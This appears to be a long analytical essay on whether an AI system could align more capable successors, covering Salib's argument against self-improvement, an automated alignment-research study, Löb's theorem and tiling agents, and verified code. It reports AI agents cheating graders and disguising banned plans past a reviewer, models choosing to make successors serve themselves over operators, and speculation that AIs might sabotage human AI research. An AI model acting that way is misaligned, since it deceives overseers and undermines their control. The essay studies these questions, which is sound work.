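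Patel makes an exception that supports the same point. In a footnote, he expects the agency problem between the AI executives of the firm he describes and its shareholders to get worse, because the copies would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

Hao and Ho found a mild form of this conflict. They told each model that it had built a more capable successor on an operator's instructions, and asked whom the successor should serve. Models without identity training chose the operator 96% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator only 41% to 46% of the time, and about as often chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves.

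### Written principles

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a published set of written principles for training a model, the AI counterpart of doctrine. It describes the values and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment and explain its rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It wants Claude to understand its circumstances well enough to work out the rules for itself, much as a member of Ouchi's clan does. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would do serious harm or where people could exploit flexibility. It also reports that training a narrow behavior can have broad effects. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may come to see itself as something that protects itself first.

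When Claude acts as an orchestrator directing copies of itself, Anthropic gives it the role of operator or user toward them, the same roles it gives to its business customers and the people who use their products. A subagent should therefore treat the orchestrator's instructions like those of a relatively trusted manager, but refuse to commit a serious ethical violation. The orchestrator should treat what its subagents send back as information. If a subagent's report contains an instruction to delete the backups, the orchestrator should consider why it is there, and has no obligation to follow it.

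Trust in this scheme depends on role, and Claude gives another Claude no extra trust for being a Claude. Anthropic gives the example of Claude negotiating for one person against an AI, possibly another Claude, that represents somebody else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. Two such copies are in the same position as the factory and the mine. They have the same training but different principals, and each would serve its client badly by revealing the price the client would accept.

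This design is sensible when copies can't be assumed to agree, but it gives up some of the efficiency that Dai hoped for, because the orchestrator has to evaluate every report. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution and that any given version could turn out to have harmful values, which is why it puts human oversight first for now. It also builds some specialized models that do not fully fit the constitution. A merged system would have the same difficulty with specialists that need little compute, which are the delegates it would copy most.

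Principles can also have effects that their authors did not write into them, as the dialogues about identity did. Hao and Ho point out that Anthropic's constitution leaves open how Claude relates to the network that produces it, and that OpenAI's published specification does not define what the model's "I" refers to. Both companies' models must still pick up some answer in training, and that answer will affect whether they treat a copy as a colleague, a rival or themselves.

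## Whether a superintelligence could align its own successors

A merged system can copy itself to get more workers of the same ability, but for a job beyond that ability it needs a more capable successor. Copying cannot produce one, because a more capable system has to differ from its maker in some way. A system is called aligned with its maker if it pursues the maker's goals. *Successor alignment*, an online glossary entry by elifland and niplav, defines the successor alignment problem as the one AIs have to solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned with them. People have the same problem with the AIs they build, and nobody knows how to solve it for systems much more capable than people.

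In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues in five steps that many AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to.

1. Any level of ability can go with any goal, so a successor will not come to share its maker's goal just by being more capable.
2. Resources and survival help with almost any goal. A successor with a different goal would therefore compete with its maker, and would probably win.
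3. Nobody has a reliable way to give a highly capable system the intended goal, and an AI builder would face much the same difficulty as people do.
4. An AI able to improve itself would also be able to understand the first three steps.
5. An AI that cannot yet align a successor therefore has reason not to build one.

Salib imagines a paper-clip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel AI starts to take apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the maker. The scenario follows the usual argument for why people should fear advanced AI, with an AI in the place of the people.

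The fourth step is Salib's own addition. An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it learns to see the danger first, to improve itself second, and to align successors last. Salib expects this order because each ability seems to include the one before it. To improve itself on purpose, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to know to see the danger. It must also be an expert in machine learning. Few of the possible capable successors are aligned, so a builder will probably learn to make unaligned ones first. Salib adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off near human ability for a time, if AIs have any influence over it.

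### Becoming the successor

Salib argues that an AI has as much reason to avoid becoming a system whose goals would conflict with its present goals as to avoid building one. This answers the objection that an AI that improves itself does not create a rival, since it might retrain on new data and remain the same agent, on the same hardware, with the same objective function (the formula that scores an AI during training). For Salib, it doesn't matter whether the improved system counts as the same individual.

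Keeping the same objective function does not ensure the same goals, because an AI may not care about the function that trained it. Researchers trained one AI to open locked chests with keys in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys earned nothing. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. Salib expects it to be common, partly because many goals earn the same reward in training and partly because a concrete goal is easier to plan around than an abstract one.

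In the paper-clip case, the first AI might have learned to value bending metal because bending earned rewards. Retraining with the same reward function could produce a system that values casting metal, which makes more clips. The new system would be an improvement according to the reward function, but a disaster according to the first AI's values, because it would divert metal to casting.

Salib's answer works against retraining. Readers of *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a short post that makes the same argument, applied it to themselves. One would refuse a brain chip that made him smarter but stopped him caring for his family. Another asked what would happen if the chip made him smarter and he then came to see some of his old values as trash. The first reader knows about the change in advance and can refuse it, but a builder that retrains itself is in the situation the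 second reader described.

### How much risk is worth taking

A merged system may have a reason not to build a successor, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose a successor with the wrong goal would leave the system with nothing. The table shows how likely the successor must be to be faithful before building it is better than continuing without one.

| Situation | Value with no successor | Value with a faithful successor | Lowest acceptable chance that it is faithful |
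|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | 100 | 150 | 67% |
| Large gain | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Modest gain, but a rival will build first | 20 | 150 | 13% |

If a successor would be worth ten times as much, a builder that cares only about the average result should accept a 90% chance of disaster. The argument against self-improvement is therefore weakest when the gains are largest, which is the case that worries people most. Builders may also dislike risk. But as one reader of the short post pointed out, an agent that accepted no risk would be paralysed, so an AI's maker also has to get its risk tolerance right.

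The builder can also wait. Suppose that in the first row the chance of a faithful successor is 70% now, and a year of research would raise it to 95% but lose 2% of the value. Building now is worth 105 on average, and waiting is worth about 140. With the larger gain, the figures are 700 and 931, so the builder should wait in both cases. Salib's argument therefore supports pausing more than refusing to build, and he says himself that an AI that solved alignment could improve itself safely.

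### Advantages of an AI builder

How long the pause lasts depends on whether an AI would find alignment easier than people do. Salib thinks the difficulty is about the same. An AI can read its objective function, but not the goals in its own parameters. A superintelligence might learn to read those too. It would then have to find the same goals in a successor whose parameters are organized differently. If it could read both, it might also try to prove that the successor keeps those goals, but such a proof faces a separate logical obstacle. Or it might try to verify the successor's code, though verification covers only what the specification states.

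An AI may not need to locate its goals in order to improve itself if it can leave them unchanged. In *truepath's Shortform*, truepath suspects that extending your own abilities is a much easier alignment problem than creating a new kind of mind from scratch. One reader of the post argued similarly that an AI already has its values and need only improve the parts that don't affect them. Another asked how it could avoid the parts that do affect them without knowing where they were. This is easy for hardware, since faster processors and more storage do not contain goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, although he thinks that great speed could change what a mind prioritizes. The problem remains inside a neural network, because goals and skills share parameters.

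A merged system's main advantage over human developers in testing a successor is that it can rerun itself as well as the successor. Human developers can also test a model thousands of times and go back to the old version if it fails, but people disagree about what they want and cannot answer a million questions about it. A merged system could give a million cases to a copy of itself and to the successor, then study every case where they chose differently, without reading any parameters. About 3,000 cases without a bad choice would justify 95% confidence that the successor goes wrong less than once in a thousand cases of that kind.

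Comparing a successor's choices with the merged system's own is least useful in the cases for which the merged system wants a successor. A more capable system should sometimes choose differently because it understands more. If the successor declines to drill where the merged system would drill, it may have seen a danger in the rock or it may care less about metal, and the merged system may be unable to tell which. The merged system can return to the old version only while it still controls the successor, because a successor whose goals had changed would not want the old ones restored.

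Small steps would reduce this difficulty. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, AIs about as capable as people would face a problem quite similar to ours, since they might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. If alignment turned out to be easy for us, the same training methods might make it easy for them. How much small steps help depends on how quickly the risk falls with step size. If one large step has a 40% chance of changing the goal, and ten small steps with a 1% chance each cover the same distance, the total risk falls to about 10%. If each small step has a 5% chance, the total is about 40% again.

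Small changes can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose the merged system gives the first founder's goal a weight of 0.5, and each successor's weight is 0.01 lower than that of the system that built it. No generation differs much from the one before, but the eleventh successor has a weight of 0.39 and plants a forest in the valley where the merged system would have built telescopes. Comparing each generation with a stored first version would catch this. The first version knows the original goal best, but it understands less of what its descendants are doing with each generation.

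Finally, the builder might have a goal that is easy to pass on. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, an AI called Agent-4 has not worked out what it ultimately wants. *AI 2027 Response* quotes the passage where Agent-4 postpones that question and builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. A goal like this is short enough to state completely, which narrows the specification gap. But a simple goal can still be hard to instil. In the keys-and-chests experiment, an AI trained to open chests learned to collect keys.

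### Builders that would not wait

Competition can force an AI to build a successor early. In the last row of the table, the threat of a rival cuts the lowest acceptable chance from 67% to 13%. Salib replies that AIs could cooperate better than people do, because they might show each other their code or predict a rival that is an exact copy, and because there would be very few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research on more advanced AI by corrupting data or adding bugs. A reader of the short post was less hopeful, arguing that agents with unclear goals can win without being aligned as long as nothing guards the world against them, so improvement will continue. On this view, the pause might come only when AIs far beyond human ability can enforce a treaty.

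Some AIs would not want to wait. Even if 99 AIs in 100 hold back, the hundredth will build the successor. truepath mentions the possibility of an AI that doesn't care much whether its later selves share its goals. Readers of the short post suggested an overconfident AI, and an AI that wants as much intelligence as possible in the universe and would build a smarter AI even if that AI destroyed it. Many of the people improving AI understand the risks, so understanding the argument evidently does not guarantee caution.

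Another reader's example applies more directly to a merged system. A person might ask an agent to speed up a machine-learning program that happens to be the agent's own code, and the agent would then be improving itself without having considered its future goals. A merged system would probably give parts of the work on its successor to specialized subagents, each told to raise some measure of ability, and they could produce a disloyal successor without wanting one.

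### What an AI counts as a flaw

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI will fix whatever it regards as flaws, which may not include the faults humans see in its goals. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, for example, will probably become more dangerous. An AI that does not care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either. If its drives conflict, it will use its other drives to resolve the conflict. If it somehow started with something like human curiosity, it might replace this with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

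Unlike Salib, the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that AIs will improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. It says today's AIs cannot do this at will, since they understand their parameters no better than people understand their own neurons. Both say that greater ability does not bring a system's goals closer to anyone else's.

Successful alignment preserves the goal that the builder actually has, which can be bad for the founders of a merged system. If the merged system had the faulty specialist's weight of 0.3 on the first founder's goal, it would see no error to correct, and the better it was at aligning successors, the more faithfully they would keep the 0.3. It might also regard weights that shift with the evidence as a flaw, since standard decision theory counts them as irrational, and make them constant, in which case one founder would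 lose something it had bargained for.

### Automated alignment researchers

Until recently there was little evidence on whether AI systems could do alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). Kirchner works at Anthropic, whose models did the research, and Chen was on its fellowship programme.

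For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct it in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote up a training method. Another instance of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or having a larger model generate the training examples. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that halved the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third scored zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following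 instructions.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations for almost every fault. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This suggests a builder needs several different tests of the same goal, because a successor can pass any one of them for the wrong reason.

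Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing it fail, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

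The agents mostly tried variations on known methods, and did so quickly. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. Trying variations is enough when the literature already contains a good approach, but a superintelligence whose successor is unlike any earlier system may have no such literature to search.

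In these experiments the builder was far more capable than the model it corrected, whereas a successor would be more capable than its builder. In a closer case, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index against Sonnet's 156. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to an alignment score of 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

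This is a small step of the kind optimists have in mind, and people had prepared much of it. Anthropic had already built the more capable model and given it some training with alignment-relevant data, and people had chosen the ten faults. Sonnet 5 helped correct a more capable model when told to, but this is little evidence for or against Salib's prediction, because the model was not going to take over Sonnet's work and Sonnet was not trying to pass on goals of its own.

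The results are encouraging for known faults, but a more capable successor may have faults that never appeared in weaker systems, and no benchmark would exist for those. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the faults of the next, which would help only if new faults resembled old ones. Some faults may also appear only during days of independent work. Each test for them would take days, compared with half an hour for the tests here, so alignment could fall behind ability. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their gains survive long further training on other tasks, which a successor that keeps learning would go through.

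The study also found slack among the agents doing the research. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The reviewers also ran on the same model as the agents, so they may share blind spots. At the same rate, a merged system that tried 150 methods on a successor should expect three or four attempts to cheat, in work where one successful cheat could affect every later generation.

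Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He is hopeful about the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. A merged system could likewise start by building an alignment specialist no more capable than itself, but it would still have to trust the specialist's judgement about systems that neither of them fully understands.

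### A merged system as the builder

A merged system would have some advantages over human developers. Its founders wrote their agreed goal as a formula, so if the system really maximizes that formula, it can score a successor's choices in any case whose outcome it can predict. Human developers have no such formula. If the merger has also absorbed every rival, the system can wait until it understands what it is building. If one serious competitor remains outside, the system loses most of this second advantage.

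Aligning a successor is harder if the founders disagreed about facts, because the successor then has to inherit the current weights on each founder's goals, the rule for changing them, and the evidence so far. A successor that copied only the current weights would pass every test until new evidence arrived. Distant successors are also harder to correct. A merged system can take back a successor running in its own data centre, but one at Proxima Centauri would act for at least 8.5 years before a correction to any of its choices could reach it.

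The merger also offers a check that a single AI lacks. The merged system could store a copy of each founder from before the merger and ask every copy whether a proposed successor serves that founder's goal. Because the founders have different origins, their copies are less likely to share blind spots than copies of the merged system. Each copy would favour a successor biased toward its own goal, but if approval had to be unanimous, the telescope founder's copy would veto the drift from 0.5 to 0.39. The copies would still be judging a system more capable than themselves, and they would miss any change whose effects they could not foresee.

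## The logical obstacle to trusting a successor by proof

Tests can show only that a successor has behaved well so far, so a merged system might want a proof that the successor will keep serving its goal. The proof cannot check each of the successor's actions, because the merged system wants a successor for choices it could not work out itself. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict that the grandmaster will win, by knowing in general how grandmasters choose moves. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that nobody can foresee in detail what a much smarter mind will do.

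Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 draft on tiling agents. A design tiles if an agent built to it approves of successors built to it, as identical tiles can cover a floor without end. Their agents take an action only after proving that it is good. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it harder than it seems for such an agent to trust a successor that follows the same rule.

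### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Anyone who relies on T believes □P → P, "if T proves P, then P is true", whatever P is. Löb showed that a consistent T proves this only for those P that it proves anyway. As *Embedded Agency* puts the theorem in symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) derives Löb's theorem in twelve lines. The derivation assumes that T proves □P → P and uses a self-referential sentence S, which reads "If T proves S, then P."

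1. If T proved S, it would also prove that it proves S, and S would then give it P. T can reproduce this argument, so T proves that if S is provable, P is provable.
2. By supposition, T proves that if P is provable, P is true. Putting the two together, T proves that if S is provable, then P.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is S itself, so T has proved S.
4. T can verify that it has proved S, and step 2 then gives it P.

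If a theory could prove that its own proofs of "1 + 1 = 3" are reliable, it would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent theory therefore cannot even prove that it will never prove 1 + 1 = 3.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes how an adversary could exploit an AI that trusted its own proofs. The adversary would pick a risky claim that becomes true once the AI endorses it, such as "All the subagents will follow this plan" when the subagents do whatever the AI endorses. The AI can see that the claim would be true if it accepted it, so by Löb's theorem it accepts it.

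### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose a merged system reasons in T and wants to send a successor to Mars. The successor also reasons in T and drills at a site only after proving that drilling there is safe.

1. From the successor's program, the merged system proves that if the successor drills at a site, then T proves the site safe.
2. It wants to prove that if the successor drills at a site, the site is safe.
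3. To get there, it needs "if T proves the site safe, it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for sites that T proves safe anyway.

The merged system would therefore have to prove every site safe in advance, but some sites are not safe. It could do without step 3 if it knew, for example, that the rig can reach only safe ground, but then it would hardly need the successor's judgement.

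The same problem arises with an assistant that only reports what it has proved. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant announces that it has proved A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true, even if it knows that the assistant reasons perfectly. It has to check every line of the proof, even though it knows the proof will pass.

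No agent in these examples has a hidden aim, so there is no slack. But the merged system still misses out on value if it turns down a faithful successor, such as the 50 it would have gained in the earlier example where a successor would raise the value of its work from 100 to 150.

### A chain of three agents

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is reliable, so the merged system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. The table shows three generations, where T₀ is ordinary arithmetic.

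| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Merged system | T₂, which is T₁ plus "whatever T₁ proves is true" | One that reasons in T₁ |
| Its successor | T₁, which is T₀ plus "whatever T₀ proves is true" | One that reasons in T₀ |
| The successor's successor | T₀ | Only one that reasons in something weaker than ordinary arithmetic |

The merged system can also trust its successor's choice of the next agent, since that choice is one more action for which the successor needs a proof in T₁. But each generation can prove less than the last, even though successors are supposed to be more capable than their makers. T₁ proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent and T₀ does not, so the last agent has to refuse any safe action whose safety depends on that fact.

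The chain also runs out. If Demski and Garrabrant are right that an agent that learns is in effect building successors, a merged system that started with T₁₀₀₀ and updated itself every day would reach ordinary arithmetic in less than three years. It could start from a theory that proves every numbered theory reliable and pick a number when it builds its first successor, but the chain would be finite from then on. An endless chain would be worse, because Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if each theory in an infinite sequence proves the next one reliable, then every theory in the sequence proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

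Limiting the length of proofs helps somewhat. For any fixed limit, T can prove that its own proofs up to that length are correct, because there are only finitely many of them. However, this correctness proof gets longer as the limit rises, so a successor restricted to proofs of a million symbols might be able to justify trusting only an agent with a lower limit. How fast the correctness proof grows is partly an open question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P in a version of Löb's theorem with limited proof lengths. The question is about programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, but the answer would also help show what a successor with limited proofs can be trusted to do.

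### Approving the thinking but not the action

The merged system could let its successor think however it likes and check every proof itself before the successor acts. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, so this could work well inside one data centre. But a successor on Mars or at Proxima Centauri would have to wait for permission before every action, which brings back the signal delay.

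Sending a copy of the checking program along with the successor does not help, because the two together are still an agent that acts on proofs in T that the merged system has not seen, which is the kind of agent the merged system could not approve. Some proofs are also too long to check. Weaver notes that a proof of A can be astronomically long while the proof that such a proof exists is short.

Weaver therefore considers a looser rule: if a proof of A would permit the machine to act, so would a proof that A is provable. This solves the problem of the assistant but leaves two others. First, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable". A should hold in either case, but the machine has proved neither half, so it may not act. Second, suppose the machine may start a mining programme only if every drill hole in an endless series will be safe. It might prove that T can show each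 single hole to be safe, yet be unable to prove that all of them are. Weaver shows that no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can always make this inference.

His own remedy adds a new term, "assertible", to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so both problems go away if the machine may act on assertible sentences. If the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and it never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

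The theory must give up the rule that every statement is either true or false for statements about assertibility. It also cannot generally move from "A is assertible" to A, because accepting that step would mean trusting all proofs, including those that use it. The merged system would therefore establish only that its successor's actions are assertibly safe, and its designers would have to decide that this is good enough.

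Ahrenbach looks for the escape in the logic of belief. Löb's theorem follows when an agent

- can form sentences that refer to themselves,
- believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple inference,
- believes every theorem of its logic, and
- believes that it believes whatever it believes.

The most common logics of knowledge and belief meet all four conditions once they allow self-reference. The best-known logic of knowledge also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, so under that logic an agent that can refer to itself would know every sentence, true or false. Ahrenbach presents two logics that avoid the theorem. He keeps self-reference, and the second and third conditions hold in all the standard systems, so the last condition is the natural one to drop. An agent that gives it up can believe a site is safe without believing that it believes this, which is a strange limitation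 for an agent that has to explain its decisions to a principal.

### Proving that proofs will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a puzzle in which a program is either offered a chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain of successors to take the chocolate.

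The obvious program accepts a successor if T proves that every chain starting from that successor keeps taking the chocolate. This program cannot accept a copy of itself, because T would have to prove that the copy will never accept a program that refuses chocolate, and hence that T does not prove that such a program meets the condition. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so by proving that something is unprovable in T, T would prove its own consistency.

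Payor redefines "good" so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The program can accept its copy because it can verify from its own code that it accepts no successor without such a proof. This guarantee is weaker because it ensures only that proofs exist, not that what they prove is true. An outsider who trusts T can infer that the proved statements are true, but the program cannot.

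Payor calls the method brittle and notes that somebody suggested it 13 years earlier. His program still rejects a harmless successor that accepts other programs after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. A merged system would meet many delegates that reason slightly differently from it, so this failure matters more than the program's success with exact copies.

### The procrastination paradox

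A theory that fully trusted its later proofs would have a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a merged system has to press a button once, on any day, and each day's version acts only if it can prove that somebody will eventually press the button. Suppose each version can also trust the next one's proofs.

1. Today's version considers leaving the button alone.
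2. It knows that tomorrow's version will always have something it is allowed to do, since pressing the button is always allowed, and that it will do only what it has proved will lead to a press on some day.
3. It trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press the button.
4. Leaving the button alone therefore satisfies its rule, and it does nothing.

Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and so does every version after it, so none of them presses the button. Each one has proved something false, as the theorem about endless chains predicts. All the versions share the goal, so closer monitoring of their aims would find nothing wrong.

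The paradox arises only when no day counts as too late to press the button, so a deadline solves it. If the button needs pressing by day 10, the version on day 10 has to press it, and the version on day 9 is right to rely on that. Making a later press less valuable also helps, because a version that compares the value of its options will press today if a press is worth 1% less tomorrow.

Goals of the form "never let this happen" are safer. If the successor must never drill through a water pipe, any failure happens on a definite day, and the version that drilled would have had a proof that this one hole was harmless. A consistent theory never proves a statement that a finite check could refute. Payor's puzzle is safe for a similar reason, since every program has to take the chocolate itself rather than leave the job to the next. Many of a merged system's tasks, such as eventually repairing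 a reactor or giving one founder its forest, are more like the button.

### Replacing proof with probability

An agent can be 99% sure that whatever it comes to believe is true without having to believe everything. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others developed a framework in which an agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it accepts a tiny inexactness in them. If it gives P a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7. No computer could carry out the required calculations, so the framework shows that this kind of self-trust is possible but not how to build it.

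Logical induction, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for it to be useful. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profit from them. If the method kept pricing a recognizable class of true statements at 0.3, a trader could keep buying them at a profit, so the price has to rise.

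Payor explained in a reply to a reader that a logical inductor comes to trust its future self: in the long run, if it learns that its later self will assign a statement a probability of 0.8, it will assign 0.8 too. But the theorem behind this allows a finite number of mistakes and doesn't bound when the last one happens. Demski and colleagues add that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A merged system that approved a successor early on might therefore be making one of these mistakes.

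Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They define trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. If such an agent chooses its entire plan in advance, it has no reason to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decisions left to trust.

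An agent that decides step by step is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

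Their best theorem therefore assumes there are no such traps. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule but does not know what they will be, as Vingean reflection requires. The theorem also requires the agent to know how valuable its best later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. It allows only self-modifications that each change one response and cannot set off further modifications, a restriction they call obviously severe.

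An informal later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about value. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most 2 units, the theorem still shows that no self-modification looks better by more than 2. For full trust, this error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every self-modification it might make. Even then, these results cover an agent's trust in its own later decisions, not in a more capable successor that reasons differently.

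### What the obstacle means for agents that act on evidence

No widely used AI agent acts only on proofs. If a merged system's successor were a large neural network, the argument about drilling on Mars would fail at its first step, because nobody could prove from the network's parameters that it drills only at sites it has proved safe. Löb's theorem would become the main difficulty only after somebody solved this problem.

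A merged system also need not demand proof that its theory is reliable. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic because generations of work have turned up no contradiction, and a merged system could assign its theory's reliability a probability very close to 1 on the same grounds. It could then approve a successor that reasons in the same theory with almost no additional risk. The obstacle applies in full only to an agent whose rules require proof, and its designers can choose other rules. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this kind of approach, accepting that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and requiring only approximate trust over a limited period.

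Engineers of self-improving programs have also replaced proof with testing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the early 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code and keep changes based on test results. It reports that an agent's score on coding benchmarks is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. A merged system that chose the successor with the best score could therefore pick one whose descendants improve less than those of a lower-scoring candidate.

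Test results can also mislead over many generations. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study automatic gates that accept or reject a program's changes to itself. No gate can be right about every possible change, for reasons related to the undecidability of program behaviour, so they also consider a gate that measures performance within fixed limits. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Their example is deliberately adversarial, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

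A merged system that relies on evidence can therefore miss some slack, and the amount depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. Even a small risk adds up if it stays constant. One of Payor's readers suggested requiring the risk to shrink fast enough for the total to stay small. If it starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total never exceeds 2%.

The difficulty is showing that the risk has shrunk. Under the earlier rule for testing successors, the first successor would have to pass about 300 tests without a failure, and the twentieth about 157 million. By then, a proof would take much less work than more tests, if the merged system could find one.

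## What verified code can and cannot guarantee

Engineers already use formal verification on some ordinary programs. A computer checks a proof that the program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of how it should behave. One proof can cover every input the program could receive, which tests rarely can. A merged system could require such a proof for every delegate it creates, whereas the check at the merger happens only once.

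### How a proof about a program works

Suppose a delegate on Mars fills a fuel tank that holds 100 litres. Its program receives requests for fuel, adds each request to the current level, and opens the valve only if the sum is at most 100. To verify the program, the merged system needs four things:

1. A specification, in this case that the level never exceeds 100 litres.
2. A model of the machine, which describes mathematically what each instruction does to the computer's memory and what opening the valve does to the tank.
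3. A proof. The tank starts empty, so the specification holds at the start. If it holds before a request, the program either leaves the level alone or raises it to a sum that it has just found to be at most 100. The specification therefore holds after any number of requests.
4. A checker, which is a short program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

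The merged system has to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not whoever found the proof, because the checker would reject a bad one. Suppose the real processor stores numbers in 8 bits, so it counts up to 255 and then starts again from 0. With 90 litres in the tank, a request for 170 gives 260, which the processor stores as 4. Because 4 is less than 100, the program opens the valve and floods the site. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about whole numbers of any size, and the processor can only store those up to 255.

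The specification has a gap too. A program that never opens the valve satisfies it perfectly and leaves the tank empty.

### When the delegate brings the proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed a scheme that relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The supplier of a program finds the proof, and the computer that will run the program only has to check it.

1. The receiver publishes its rules, such as which parts of memory a program may change.
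2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rules.
3. The receiver works out, from the program itself, a formula that guarantees obedience if it is true.
4. The receiver checks that the proof establishes this formula, and only then runs the program.

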